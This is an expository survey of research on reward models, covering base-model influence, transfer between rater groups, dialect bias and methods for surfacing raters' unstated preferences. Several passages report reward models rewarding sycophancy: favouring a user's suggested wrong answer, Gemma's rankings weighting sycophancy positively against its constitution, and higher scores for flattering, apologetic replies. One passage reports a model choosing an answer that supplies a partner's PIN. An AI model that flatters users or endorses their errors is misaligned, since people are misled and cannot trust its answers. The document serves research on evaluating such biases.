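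Reward training can also matter more than the base model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions that each could answer correctly, after adding a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. Two models built on Llama 3.1 8B by different developers favoured the wrong answer 31 and 58 per cent of the time. The developer of the 31 per cent model also applied the same training procedure to Qwen, and the resulting model favoured the wrong answer 24 per cent of the time. Changing the developer therefore made a difference of 27 percentage points, compared with 7 for changing the base model.

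All five models also scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. The models have different bases, but their shared error could come from either the preference data or something common to their pretraining, and this test doesn't distinguish between them.

Research on chatbots suggests a larger role for the base model. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated how models traded off being informative against being kind. They based the estimates on the replies models chose in scenes such as one in which somebody has baked a bad cake and asks how it tasted. They trained eight versions, combining two base models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The base model seemed to affect the final balance more than the dataset or the method did. The largest changes came in the first quarter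 of training, which resembles the early narrowing in the reward models.

### Other people's standards

A reward model can go beyond its raters because some of its preferences came from pretraining, before it was trained on their judgments. Pretraining text comes from many people, who Fish would say belong to many interpretive communities, and a company decides how much of each kind of writing to include. The most likely explanation for Llama's and Gemma's leanings is that their training text differed, but nobody has traced either leaning to particular texts.

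The base model may also contain the preferences of an earlier group of raters. Developers often start from a language model that its maker has already tuned to follow instructions, as Christian and colleagues did in their controlled runs. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models built on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The one built on the plain pretrained version scored 64.7 per cent on RewardBench's safety questions, and the one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 84.6 per cent. Both were trained on the same kind of preference data, so the 20-point gain came from Meta's tuning.

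That is a large improvement as measured by RewardBench, but it could be a change for the worse for a developer whose raters had a different idea of safety. A departure from the raters' standards also isn't an improvement just because it came from a wider range of people. Suppose our two reward models, which learned from the same raters, compare a story about a woman who leaves her family to paint with one about a woman who comes home. If the Llama-based model prefers the first and the Gemma-based model prefers the second, at most one of them can be right about which story is better.

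If $b$ is the tutors' shared error, as before, and $m$ is the leaning that remains from the base model, the total error is $b + m$. The leaning reduces the error only if it is opposite in direction to $b$ and less than twice as large. If the tutors favour quiet endings by 1.2, a leaning of 0.6 towards loud ones would halve the error, but a leaning of 3 would produce a larger error of 1.8 towards loud endings. A leaning of 0.6 towards quiet endings would also increase the error to 1.8. We can't work out $b$ from the tutors' verdicts, so we can't use them to tell which of these has happened.

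In 2025, Christian and colleagues used data from the website EloEverything to compare reward models with people in general. More than 12,000 users of the site had made about 1.8 million comparisons between things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. The reward models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' ranking and 0.55 with one another. The users ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average.

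The users weren't a representative sample, and they weren't the models' raters, so these figures don't show how far the models differ from the people who trained them. Some of the disagreements were clearly faults in the models. Among more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 200th for the users and about 6,600th for the models. The researchers suspect that the preference data caused this, because names of groups often appear in the harmful answers that raters reject.

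### Facts the raters didn't know

Knowledge from pretraining is most likely to help when the raters have the right standard but lack a fact they need to apply it. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 language models on the same preference data, and the best base model of each size beat the usual choice, Llama 3, by 3 to 14 per cent on RewardBench. Base models that did well on some general tests of language and reasoning also tended to make more accurate reward models. These results are only indirect evidence, because they don't show that any reward model contained knowledge its raters lacked.

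Suppose the tutors mark down historical mistakes whenever they notice them. They catch a telephone in a Tudor palace, but they all miss a cook peeling potatoes in England in 1300, two centuries before Europeans had potatoes. A language model may have learned from other texts when potatoes arrived. If the reward model learned from the tutors to penalise historical mistakes, it could apply their standard to a mistake they had missed.

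But like the human simulator, the reward model might learn to penalise only the mistakes that tutors notice. The programme could test this by taking pairs of otherwise identical stories, planting an error that tutors usually miss in one of each pair, and checking whether the reward model scores the correct version higher. It would use a history of the potato, rather than the tutors' judgments, to determine which version was correct. It could then repeat the test with a reward model built on a base model that lacks the relevant facts, to see whether the knowledge came from pretraining.

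## How well does a model of one group predict another group's judgements?

A history of the potato can show whether a story contains an anachronism, but no reference book records whether the story's ending works. For that kind of question, the closest thing to an outside check is often another group of people. If a reward model trained on the twelve tutors' choices predicted the choices of a library's reading group better than the tutors' own choices did, it would have exceeded the tutors in how well its judgements extend to other readers.

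### The right baseline

Suppose a single tutor matches the reading group's majority on 65 per cent of pairs, and a reward model trained on the tutors' judgements matches it on 68 per cent. The model may have learned something about readers that the tutors missed, or it may only have removed the tutors' random errors.

Let $s$ be the share of pairs on which the tutors' settled view agrees with the reading group's majority, and let $p$ be the probability that a judge follows the tutors' settled view. If lapses are equally common on all pairs, the judge matches the reading group with probability

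$$sp + (1-s)(1-p).$$

The second term covers cases where a tutor mistakenly departs from the tutors' view on a pair that divides the two groups, and so happens to agree with the reading group. With $s = 0.70$, the results are as follows.

| Judge | Follows the tutors' settled view | Matches the reading group |
|---|---|---|
| One tutor | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Reward model | 95.0% | 68.0% |
| Majority of three tutors | 95.7% | 68.3% |
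| Majority of eleven tutors | 99.9% | 70.0% |

The model beats a single tutor by three points without having learned anything about the reading group, but it does worse than a vote of eleven tutors. It is therefore fairer to compare the model with a majority vote of the tutors, preferably a large group of them, because a majority of three still contains some random error. If a model reached 75 per cent, pooling the tutors' verdicts couldn't explain all of its accuracy, though the extra accuracy might come from the base model.

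If the test uses individual verdicts from the reading group, even a perfect model of the group's majority will get some of them wrong. A model trained on the reading group itself would give a realistic estimate of the best possible score.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that InstructGPT's reward models were only 2.8 percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of labellers whose data they hadn't trained on. The test lacked this baseline because most comparisons had a single labeller, so there was usually no majority judgement to measure the models against.

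### Whose opinions do the scores resemble?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compares seven public reward models with 60 groups of people, defined by features such as age, income and religion. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 questions from opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Yang converted each model's scores into percentages, as if the model were a population choosing among the answers, and measured their alignment with each group's answers. An alignment of 1 means that the two sets of percentages are identical.

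How closely a model matched people depended more on the model than on the group. On a second dataset, the models' alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the models tended to match the same groups best. When survey groups were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the average correlation between models' rankings was 0.67, with a high of 0.91 for income groups and a low of 0.05 for citizenship. The closest match was with people from the American South who had less formal education.

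The alignment measure gives higher scores to reward models without strong preferences. Suppose a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent over four answers that run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A model that scored all four equally would have an alignment of 0.83, while one that put all its weight on the group's favourite answer would have 0.67. This may partly explain the difference between models, and also why groups with more extreme political views tended to rank low, since their answers are probably less evenly spread.

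Yang also tried to steer the models towards a particular group through the prompt, but found no evidence that this overcame their existing biases. The seven models date from around 2023, so newer ones may respond better to such prompts. Yang compared the models with survey respondents, not with the people who labelled their training data, so the results show whose opinions the scores resemble but not whether the models exceed their raters' standards.

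### The same answers in another dialect

A reward model can also apply its raters' standard less reliably when people write differently. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tests 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that Black people speak in the United States and Canada. The researchers rewrote RewardBench's non-programming questions and answers in the dialect, using rules that its speakers had checked. They kept the benchmark's original labels for which answer was better.

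All 17 models chose the better answer less often in the rewritten version. The average drop was 4 percentage points and the largest was 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model correctly chose a refusal when the question was in mainstream English, but chose an answer that supplied a number when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

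The models also scored the rewritten answers lower than the mainstream versions, even when the user had written in African American Language. About half the models leaned the other way on texts that people had written or translated themselves. Neither test is ideal. Clumsy rewriting could account for some of the bias in the first. The texts in the second were mainly social media posts and transcribed speech, which are unlike the material that reward models usually score, and the researchers had to score them without an accompanying question.

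The researchers suggest that the models lose accuracy partly because preference data contains too little African American Language. But they didn't ask speakers of the dialect to judge the rewritten pairs, so the study doesn't measure how well the models predict those speakers' preferences. It would also help to have people like the original raters judge the rewritten pairs. If their judgements stayed the same while the model's preferences changed, the model would have failed to apply the raters' standard to the dialect, even though the raters could.

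### How much do social groups differ?

Some differences in how groups rate the same answers carry over to models trained on their ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics. By their estimates, men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

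The researchers then trained seven language models on ratings from one group at a time, using a method that adjusts the model directly, without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The researchers describe these as differences of a few percentage points.

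GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85 per cent of the time. The researchers did not measure transfer, which would have required asking men and women to judge both models' answers. They did measure agreement within each group, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, so members of the same group often disagreed.

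In another of their experiments, training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, and training on the average rating for each answer reduced it by 0.229, but training on the majority's rating reduced it by only 0.158. Averaging and voting both leave one rating per answer, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference between them. When people give graded ratings, a group's average may therefore be a harder baseline to beat than its majority.

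Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, examined disagreement within and between groups using three datasets in which many people judged whether the same texts were offensive. They divided each verdict into the view of a broad population, the typical departure from that view among people with the rater's background, and a remainder specific to the rater. No single characteristic, such as country or age, explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in verdicts on the same text. Overall agreement was between 63 and 71 per cent, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

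Even a gap of 3.1 points in agreement can reflect a substantial difference between groups. If 30 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another call a text offensive, two people from the same group agree 55 per cent of the time on average, and two people from different groups agree 54 per cent of the time. The gap in agreement is the square of the difference between the groups, which here is $0.1^2$, or one point. For two equally large groups, a gap of 3.1 points would correspond to a typical difference of about 18 percentage points. A difference of this size hardly affects predictions about individuals, but it could easily change which verdict has a majority.

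The same pattern appeared when Wang and colleagues told language models about each rater's background. Accuracy on individual verdicts stayed at about 59 per cent for models prompted without further training. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text, the squared error in the predicted share of people who found it offensive fell from 0.191 to about 0.13. Averaging removed much of the individual variation that had hidden the groups' differences.

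Their most direct test of transfer used judgements from raters in 21 countries. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after holding out one group for each characteristic, including Brazilians and people aged 50 or over. During testing, the model received each rater's profile along with the text.

| | Groups in the training data | Groups set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on individual verdicts (guessing gives 50%) | 54.6% | 55.6% |
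| Accuracy on the majority view across raters | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Squared error in the predicted share | 0.070 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual shares | 0.48 | 0.37 |

The accuracy figures count offensive and inoffensive verdicts equally. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model can generalise to unfamiliar groups. The first row only weakly supports this, since a model that barely beats guessing on familiar raters has little accuracy to lose on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy clearly declines in the last two rows, though some of the decline may come from the test itself. The groups set aside were probably smaller, which makes the share of raters who call a text offensive a noisier measure. If people are evenly divided on a text, that share has a variance of 0.05 with five raters, compared with 0.0125 with twenty. A useful baseline would be the share of familiar raters who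 called each text offensive. If that predicted the unfamiliar raters' judgements as well as the model did, the model would have added nothing to a simple count.

Transfer also depends on the question. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate, for 150 pairs of answers, how ten people would divide between the two. A public reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when a question had a single correct answer, and at 0.57 when several answers could be correct. The latter correlation fell to 0.25 on datasets that the model hadn't trained on, though that figure comes from only 34 pairs. The annotators' estimates may also differ from how people would actually divide.

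### Trained writers and lay readers

Tutors in a writing programme differ from most readers in their training, and in recent experiments training has mattered more than demographic differences did. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers from graduate creative writing programmes (MFAs) competed with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Expert and lay judges compared the results without knowing who had written them.

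When the language models worked only from prompts, the 28 expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7 per cent of cases. After the researchers trained the models on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing in 62 per cent. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing in both conditions.

A reward model that learned from the lay judges only to prefer the AI version would match 17 per cent of the experts' choices in the first condition and 62 per cent in the second, although neither the model nor the judges had changed. A single figure for transfer between two groups can therefore be misleading, because the figure depends on which texts the groups compare.

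These groups also show how removing random error can make transfer worse. In a closely related experiment, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 college-educated general readers hardly agreed about writing quality. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 among readers with Master of Fine Arts training. As a group, the general readers still favoured writing from prompted AI models, choosing it in 50 to 62 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model.

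Suppose a lay reader picks the AI version 60 per cent of the time and an expert picks it 17 per cent of the time, regardless of the pair. Their choices will match on 43 per cent of pairs. A model that always sides with the lay majority will pick the AI version every time, so it will match the expert on only 17 per cent. In the formula for the reading group, $s$ is now less than one half, so a judge who follows the first group more faithfully matches the second less often. A reward model could therefore predict lay judgements very well and still predict expert judgements worse than almost any lay reader would.

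Both experiments used 28 trained judges and may overlap, so they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations. Earlier comparisons of AI and human writing conflicted. In some, lay readers preferred AI texts even to those of canonical authors such as Shakespeare, and in others, experts consistently preferred human texts. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) attributes some of this conflict to differences between readers. It describes readers' preferences as weighted combinations of measurable text features, much as the psychologists had described clinicians' judgements, and identifies two main types of reader. One type, mostly lay readers, prioritised features such as readability, complex sentences and a varied vocabulary.

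Such weights can show where two groups differ, as they did when Underwood compared models of different readers. To measure transfer, researchers could train one reward model on experts' choices and another on lay readers' choices, then test both models on both groups. They would also need to know how well each group's majority choices predicted the other group's choices. Because the 516 readers barely agree, establishing a majority choice for each pair would require many judgements.

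### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

A well-known medical study found that a model could detect signs that experts' grades had missed when it learned from patients instead. Radiologists grade the severity of arthritis in a knee from an X-ray. But patients from different racial and socioeconomic groups reported different amounts of pain, on average, even when their knees had received the same grade. In 2021, Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' pain from the X-rays. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they used 25,049 observations of 2,877 people for training and 11,320 observations of another 1,295 people for validation.

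According to *Assessing Pain Research*, the network predicted reported pain 61 per cent better than traditional measures did and accounted for about five times as much of the racial disparity in pain. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* describes the disparities as "eliminated". That is too strong if the first summary is right, because five times a small share of a disparity can be much less than all of it. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* considers the study novel because Pierson and colleagues built the algorithm to remedy a disparity rather than just detect one.

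To see why the labels mattered, let $u$ be the damage that radiologists grade and $v$ some other sign in the X-ray that they leave out. Apart from random error,

$$\text{grade} = u, \qquad \text{pain} = u + v.$$

If $u$ and $v$ are unrelated, a network trained on the grades does best by predicting $u$, because any weight on $v$ makes its predictions worse. A network trained on pain does best by predicting $u + v$, even if it has the same design and uses the same X-rays. Hiring more radiologists would produce a more precise estimate of $u$, but the first network would still do best by ignoring $v$.

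The patients already knew how much their knees hurt, so the network didn't exceed them. It predicted pain better than the radiologists did because it had learned from patients. The radiologists' knowledge was still useful, since Pierson and colleagues also trained the network to predict 19 image features that radiologists look for.

Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure, because pain depends on more than the knee and people may use the same scale differently. A surgeon who wants to know how badly a joint has worn might reasonably prefer the radiologists' grade, but anyone who wants to predict pain should collect labels from the people who feel it. Likewise, if the writing programme wants to predict which stories library readers will enjoy, it should ask library readers, however skilled its tutors are.

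### Fitting the model to new people

A model trained on everyone's judgements may still predict some people's judgements badly. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary reward model on a dataset with several styles of preference, some much rarer than others. The model correctly predicted 78.8 per cent of choices in the majority style but only 31.5 per cent in the minority styles. Reversing its predictions would have made them more accurate for the minority styles, as it would have for the experts in the writing example.

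Giving the rarer preferences more weight in training raised the minority figure to 72.7 per cent and lowered the majority's to 76.4. Zhao and colleagues instead trained a specialised model for each group, then trained one model to reproduce them all, which reached 74.5 per cent for the minority and 78.7 for the majority. Their method requires each person's group label only during training. It also uses a record of the person's earlier choices, so it can't adapt to someone with no recorded choices.

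Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a simpler way to adapt a reward model to people outside the original rater group. They assume that people care about the same underlying features of an answer but weight them differently. Person $h$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ the score

$$r_h(x,y) = w_{h1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{hd}\,\phi_d(x,y),$$

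where each $\phi$ measures a feature and each $w_h$ is that person's weight for it. The developer records which rater made each comparison and trains the model to learn the features and the raters' weights together. Raters don't have to name the features. When a new person arrives, the developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only that person's weights, which takes far less data.

The researchers tested this on simulated people, using between 10 and 90 comparisons from each new person. Each person was a formula that combined ratings of an answer's helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and obedience to instructions. When the simulated raters mostly agreed, two of the three new people already shared the majority's preferences on about 70 per cent of pairs, and adapting the model to them helped little. Adapting it helped more with the third, who disliked one of the qualities that the raters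 valued.

The benefit was clearest when the researchers trained on raters with opposing tastes. An ordinary reward model, which couldn't distinguish between raters, did no better than guessing. The model with separate weights did roughly as well as it had when the raters agreed. In another test, the researchers used eight public reward models in place of raters and treated each in turn as the newcomer. Given enough comparisons, the adapted model matched or beat the ordinary one. But the test included only pairs on which at least three of the eight models disagreed with the majority, which favours a method designed for disagreement.

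The raters also have to differ among themselves on the qualities that a newcomer may weight differently. If all twelve tutors gave every quality the same weight, a single feature, the tutors' shared score, would be enough to reproduce their choices. A newcomer's weight could then only scale or reverse that score. A library reader who shares the tutors' view of plots but prefers loud endings would need one feature for plots and another for endings. Training favours separating the two only if the tutors differ in the relative weight they give them. If they don't, ten comparisons from the library reader won't be enough, and the programme will have to collect enough verdicts from readers like her to learn the missing feature.

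## What can a reward model show a group about its own standards?

Someone who studies a reward model, or the verdicts it was trained on, might discover a taste that all twelve tutors share without noticing. Underwood and Sellers learned about poetry reviewers in a similar way, long after the reviewers had died. The tutors are still alive, so they can read the findings and respond.

A discovered rule should predict new verdicts better than the tutors' stated criteria do, and it should be one the tutors wouldn't have mentioned if asked. The second condition is easy to overlook.

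### What people say they want and what they reward

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared people's stated priorities with their ratings in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how much they valued seven qualities in an AI answer, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, so the researchers could compare answers to the same request.

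Length was more strongly linked to the ratings than anything else the researchers measured, although it wasn't one of the seven qualities. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after controlling for the other features and for which model wrote the answer. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with scores 2.1 points lower. Phrases expressing caution, which the researchers used as a sign of safety, made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that people also favoured wordier answers in two other datasets, by different amounts.

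On average, people who gave a quality higher priority didn't give detectably more weight to its textual signs, but they did favour models that other participants had perceived as strong in that quality. Participants also tended to perceive longer answers as more factual. A rater who says she chose an answer because it was informative may therefore be describing her impression accurately without realising that length contributed to it. Similarly, a tutor may sincerely prefer endings that feel earned without realising that quiet endings feel earned to her more easily.

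However, the survey had no question about length, and participants could talk about it when they had the chance. Chen and colleagues searched the participants' written comments and found that 24 per cent of participants had asked for longer or more detailed answers and 7 per cent for shorter ones, though the search rules missed most such requests. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations. A programme that finds an unstated rule in its tutors' verdicts should check whether anyone ever asked them about it.

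### Splitting choices into readable features

Researchers can look for preferences that nobody thought to ask about by using a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, and a single number usually contributes to many ideas. An autoencoder learns to convert this list into a set of features and then rebuild the list from them. In the standard version, which *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes, the conversion is

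$$\mathbf{f} = \operatorname{ReLU}(W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the original list, training sets $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder is sparse because training keeps most features at zero for any given text. This makes each feature more likely to correspond to something a person can recognise.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to seven preference datasets. They converted both answers in each pair into lists of numbers, subtracted one list from the other, and trained an autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder had 32 features, with about four active for any one pair. The sign of a feature indicated which answer had more of it.

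GPT-5 then read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described how the answers differed. A smaller AI model applied this description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept it only if the results correlated with the feature. Finally, they estimated how each feature was related to people's choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell).$$

In this formula, $z$ is the feature, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta$ is the weight of interest. The result is a very small reward model that a person can read. The table lists some of the findings as changes in an answer's win rate, with length held constant.

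| Source of the choices | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Visitors to LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| PRISM participants | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM participants | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Annotators for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
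| Annotators for the Community Alignment dataset | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |

The features predicted people's choices fairly well, averaging 0.672 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A full reward model scored 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of its improvement over guessing. But this share ranged from 93 per cent on LMArena to 30 per cent on HH-RLHF, so a group with preferences like those in HH-RLHF would learn rather little about itself from the list. *SparseRM* (2025) likewise reports limited performance when a reward model receives only the values of its sparse features.

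### Removing features from a trained model

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a study posted on an internet forum, examined the internals of a reward model already trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers trained autoencoders on six of the model's layers, with about 32,000 features each. Using the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, they estimated how much each feature mattered, then removed the top 300 one at a time to see how the score changed.

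Some of the features were very simple. The model penalised "I don't know" and web addresses. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and replies that told users they were right and apologised scored much higher. Removing the relevant features reduced these effects but often left part of them unexplained.

One reader asked whether the researchers could have found the same things by looking at high-scoring answers and editing them. Another searched the training data for "https://" and found 940 pairs where only the rejected answer contained it, and 199 where only the preferred answer did. This suggests that the model learned from the labels to give lower scores to answers with web addresses, and that finding this didn't require an autoencoder. The autoencoder was still useful for checking which features an edit had changed.

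The annotators may have rejected invented links, or poor answers that happened to contain links, so the count doesn't show that they disliked web addresses as such. They also preferred the answer with the link in 17 per cent of these pairs. The model was weak, and its penalty for web addresses only describes how it scores answers. Somebody would have to ask the annotators, or give them new pairs, to find out whether they had a rule against web addresses.

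### Compressing choices into principles

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried to express a group's preferences directly in sentences. Some developers give an AI model a constitution, a list of written principles, and have it judge answers by those principles. Findeis and colleagues worked backwards from choices people had already made, looking for the short list of principles that would best enable a language model to reproduce those choices.

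Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer.
2. A program groups similar suggestions.
3. It keeps one suggestion from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the researchers count how often it gives the recorded choice.
5. They discard principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and keep the best of the rest.

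They first tried this on invented data with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The principles the method produced often closely matched those rules. GPT-4o predicted real human choices about as well without the principles as with them, because it already shared most of the preferences. Accurate predictions on such data therefore can't show whether the principles describe the people or GPT-4o.

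Reversing all the labels was a better test. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with only 27 per cent of the reversed choices. With principles drawn from 65 of the pairs, it agreed with 66 per cent of the reversed choices on 65 new pairs. In a larger version, with 324 pairs for drawing principles and 324 for testing them, agreement was 34 per cent without principles and 61 per cent with them. The principles must have contained information about the labels that GPT-4o didn't have by default.

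Findeis and colleagues call the result a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data. It loses some information because, by default, the method keeps only principles that apply to at least 10 per cent of pairs. If the tutors had a firm but unspoken objection to stories narrated by the dead, and such stories appeared in one pair in fifty, the method would discard that objection.

### Weighting criteria that have names

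The third approach starts with a list of criteria and estimates how much each one counts. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 criteria, each with its own scoring scale. Many rarely came up in their tests, so they used 89. If $s_j$ is an answer's score on criterion $j$, its reward is

$$r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_{89}s_{89}.$$

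The labels came from AI models instead of people. Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS each ranked candidate answers using the constitution as a guide, and the researchers found the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings. To score an answer for sycophancy, the model compared it with new answers written after the user's opinion was removed from the prompt, and judged whether the substance had changed.

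The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma had apparently rewarded sycophancy despite its written instructions, and the researchers could see this from one number. However, the same model ranked the answers and scored them for sycophancy, so an error common to both tasks could have affected the weight.

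A list of criteria can also hide a bias. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour jobs that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the chatbot, while the weighted criteria largely did not. One criterion measured whether an answer treated men and women differently, but none recorded which of them benefited. This protected the chatbot, but it also meant the weights would have given little sign of the stereotype to anyone trying to find out what the labellers were doing.

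### Whether a finding is about the raters

Any of these methods can pick up something other than the raters' standards. The features that Movva and colleagues found depend on how a particular text model represents answers, and GPT-5 wrote the feature descriptions. When they repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different text model, and again with a different random seed, they found very similar features. The features are therefore less likely to be an artifact of one model, but they could still reflect a bias that many text models share.

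The choice of answers also limits what a group can learn from its ratings, because raters can't show a preference about something that doesn't vary among the answers they compare. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and in whether the model engaged with the topic. Community Alignment used one model to write four deliberately different answers, which varied more in content.

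The sample can also make raters appear to have a preference they don't have. Community Alignment's annotators seem to object strongly to environmental sustainability, but 75 per cent of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question, so the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. A reward model trained on their choices might still mark down answers that mention sustainability where it is relevant.

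Some of these annotators had explained their choices in writing. An AI judge found that 60 per cent of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the features active for that pair, compared with 33 per cent when the features were chosen at random from the inactive ones. This is good evidence that the features are real, but the ones that matched are less of a discovery, because the annotators had already put those reasons into words. The most interesting features for a group would be ones that predict its choices but never appear in its explanations, and this check can't confirm those.

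Different methods also give different accounts of a group's standards. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten findings from their own method and from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of the 50 findings from each method, 43 from theirs and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI had a statistically significant link with people's choices. When they analyzed both lists together, 34 and 21 remained significant, so neither list made the other redundant. Inverse Constitutional AI generally produced broader principles, which few groups would be surprised to learn they held, and it missed the LMArena visitors' dislike of refusals.

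All these accounts are more reliable for a group than for one person. Chen and colleagues estimated each participant's weights separately from two random halves of that person's conversations, and the two sets had an average correlation of only 0.02. Their simulations showed that the correlation could be this low even if people really differed, because a typical participant had only six conversations. Personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone together improved it by 1.11. The writing programme could therefore learn what its tutors reward as a group well before it could tell any one tutor what she rewards.

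### What the tutors make of it

Suppose the programme scores its stories on forty criteria, fits the weights to the tutors' verdicts, and finds a weight of 1.2 on quiet endings. If two stories are otherwise equal, the tutors will choose the one with the quiet ending 77 per cent of the time. The handbook doesn't mention quiet endings. Its criteria predict 64 per cent of the verdicts on new pairs, and adding quiet endings raises this to 70 per cent.

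One tutor objects that they care about whether the writer has prepared the ending, not whether it is quiet, and that the loud endings in student stories are usually unprepared. This could explain the old verdicts just as well. To test it, the director could give the tutors two versions of the same story, one with a quiet ending and one with a loud ending, both equally well prepared. If the tutors no longer favour the quiet version, the objection was right, and the weight on quietness reflected the stories in the sample. If they still choose the quiet version three times in four, preparation isn't the whole explanation.

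The tutors would then know that they prefer quiet endings, but not whether the preference is a fault. They might disown it as a habit from graduate school that their handbook gives them no reason to keep. Or they might defend it by arguing that a quiet ending shows trust in the reader, and add a sentence to the handbook. The weight would be 1.2 in either case, so it can't show which response is right. Either response could also be a rationalisation, since earlier experiments cited by Chen and colleagues found that people can give reasons even for choices they never made. The director could reduce this risk by asking the tutors whether quietness ought to count before telling them that it does.

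In the published studies, this judgement came from outside the group. Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy counts as a fault because the constitution discourages sycophancy. Movva and colleagues decided that LMArena's visitors were wrong to vote against refusals, because the response they preferred was often unsafe. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a benchmark's safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (guessing would give 25), and its other results stayed within the margin of error.

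That change was sensible for a developer who wants a safe chatbot. But the visitors hadn't changed their minds, and the benchmark reflects other people's view of safety. In Coyne's terms, the developer was treating the visitors as extensions of its own judgement, whom it could overrule. Reversing their votes would falsify the evidence if the votes were supposed to show what visitors want.

With a weighted sum, the programme can revise the standard without changing any verdicts, but the result depends on the method. Suppose the tutors disown their taste for quiet endings, and the director deletes quietness from the list and fits the weights again. If quiet endings tend to come with short sentences, at a correlation of 0.5, a least-squares fit to the tutors' marks could give short sentences a new weight of 0.6. A story one standard deviation quieter than average would still gain about 0.3 points,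 a quarter of the original 1.2. It would be better to keep quietness in the fit, so that its weight captures the tutors' taste, and then set only that weight to zero.

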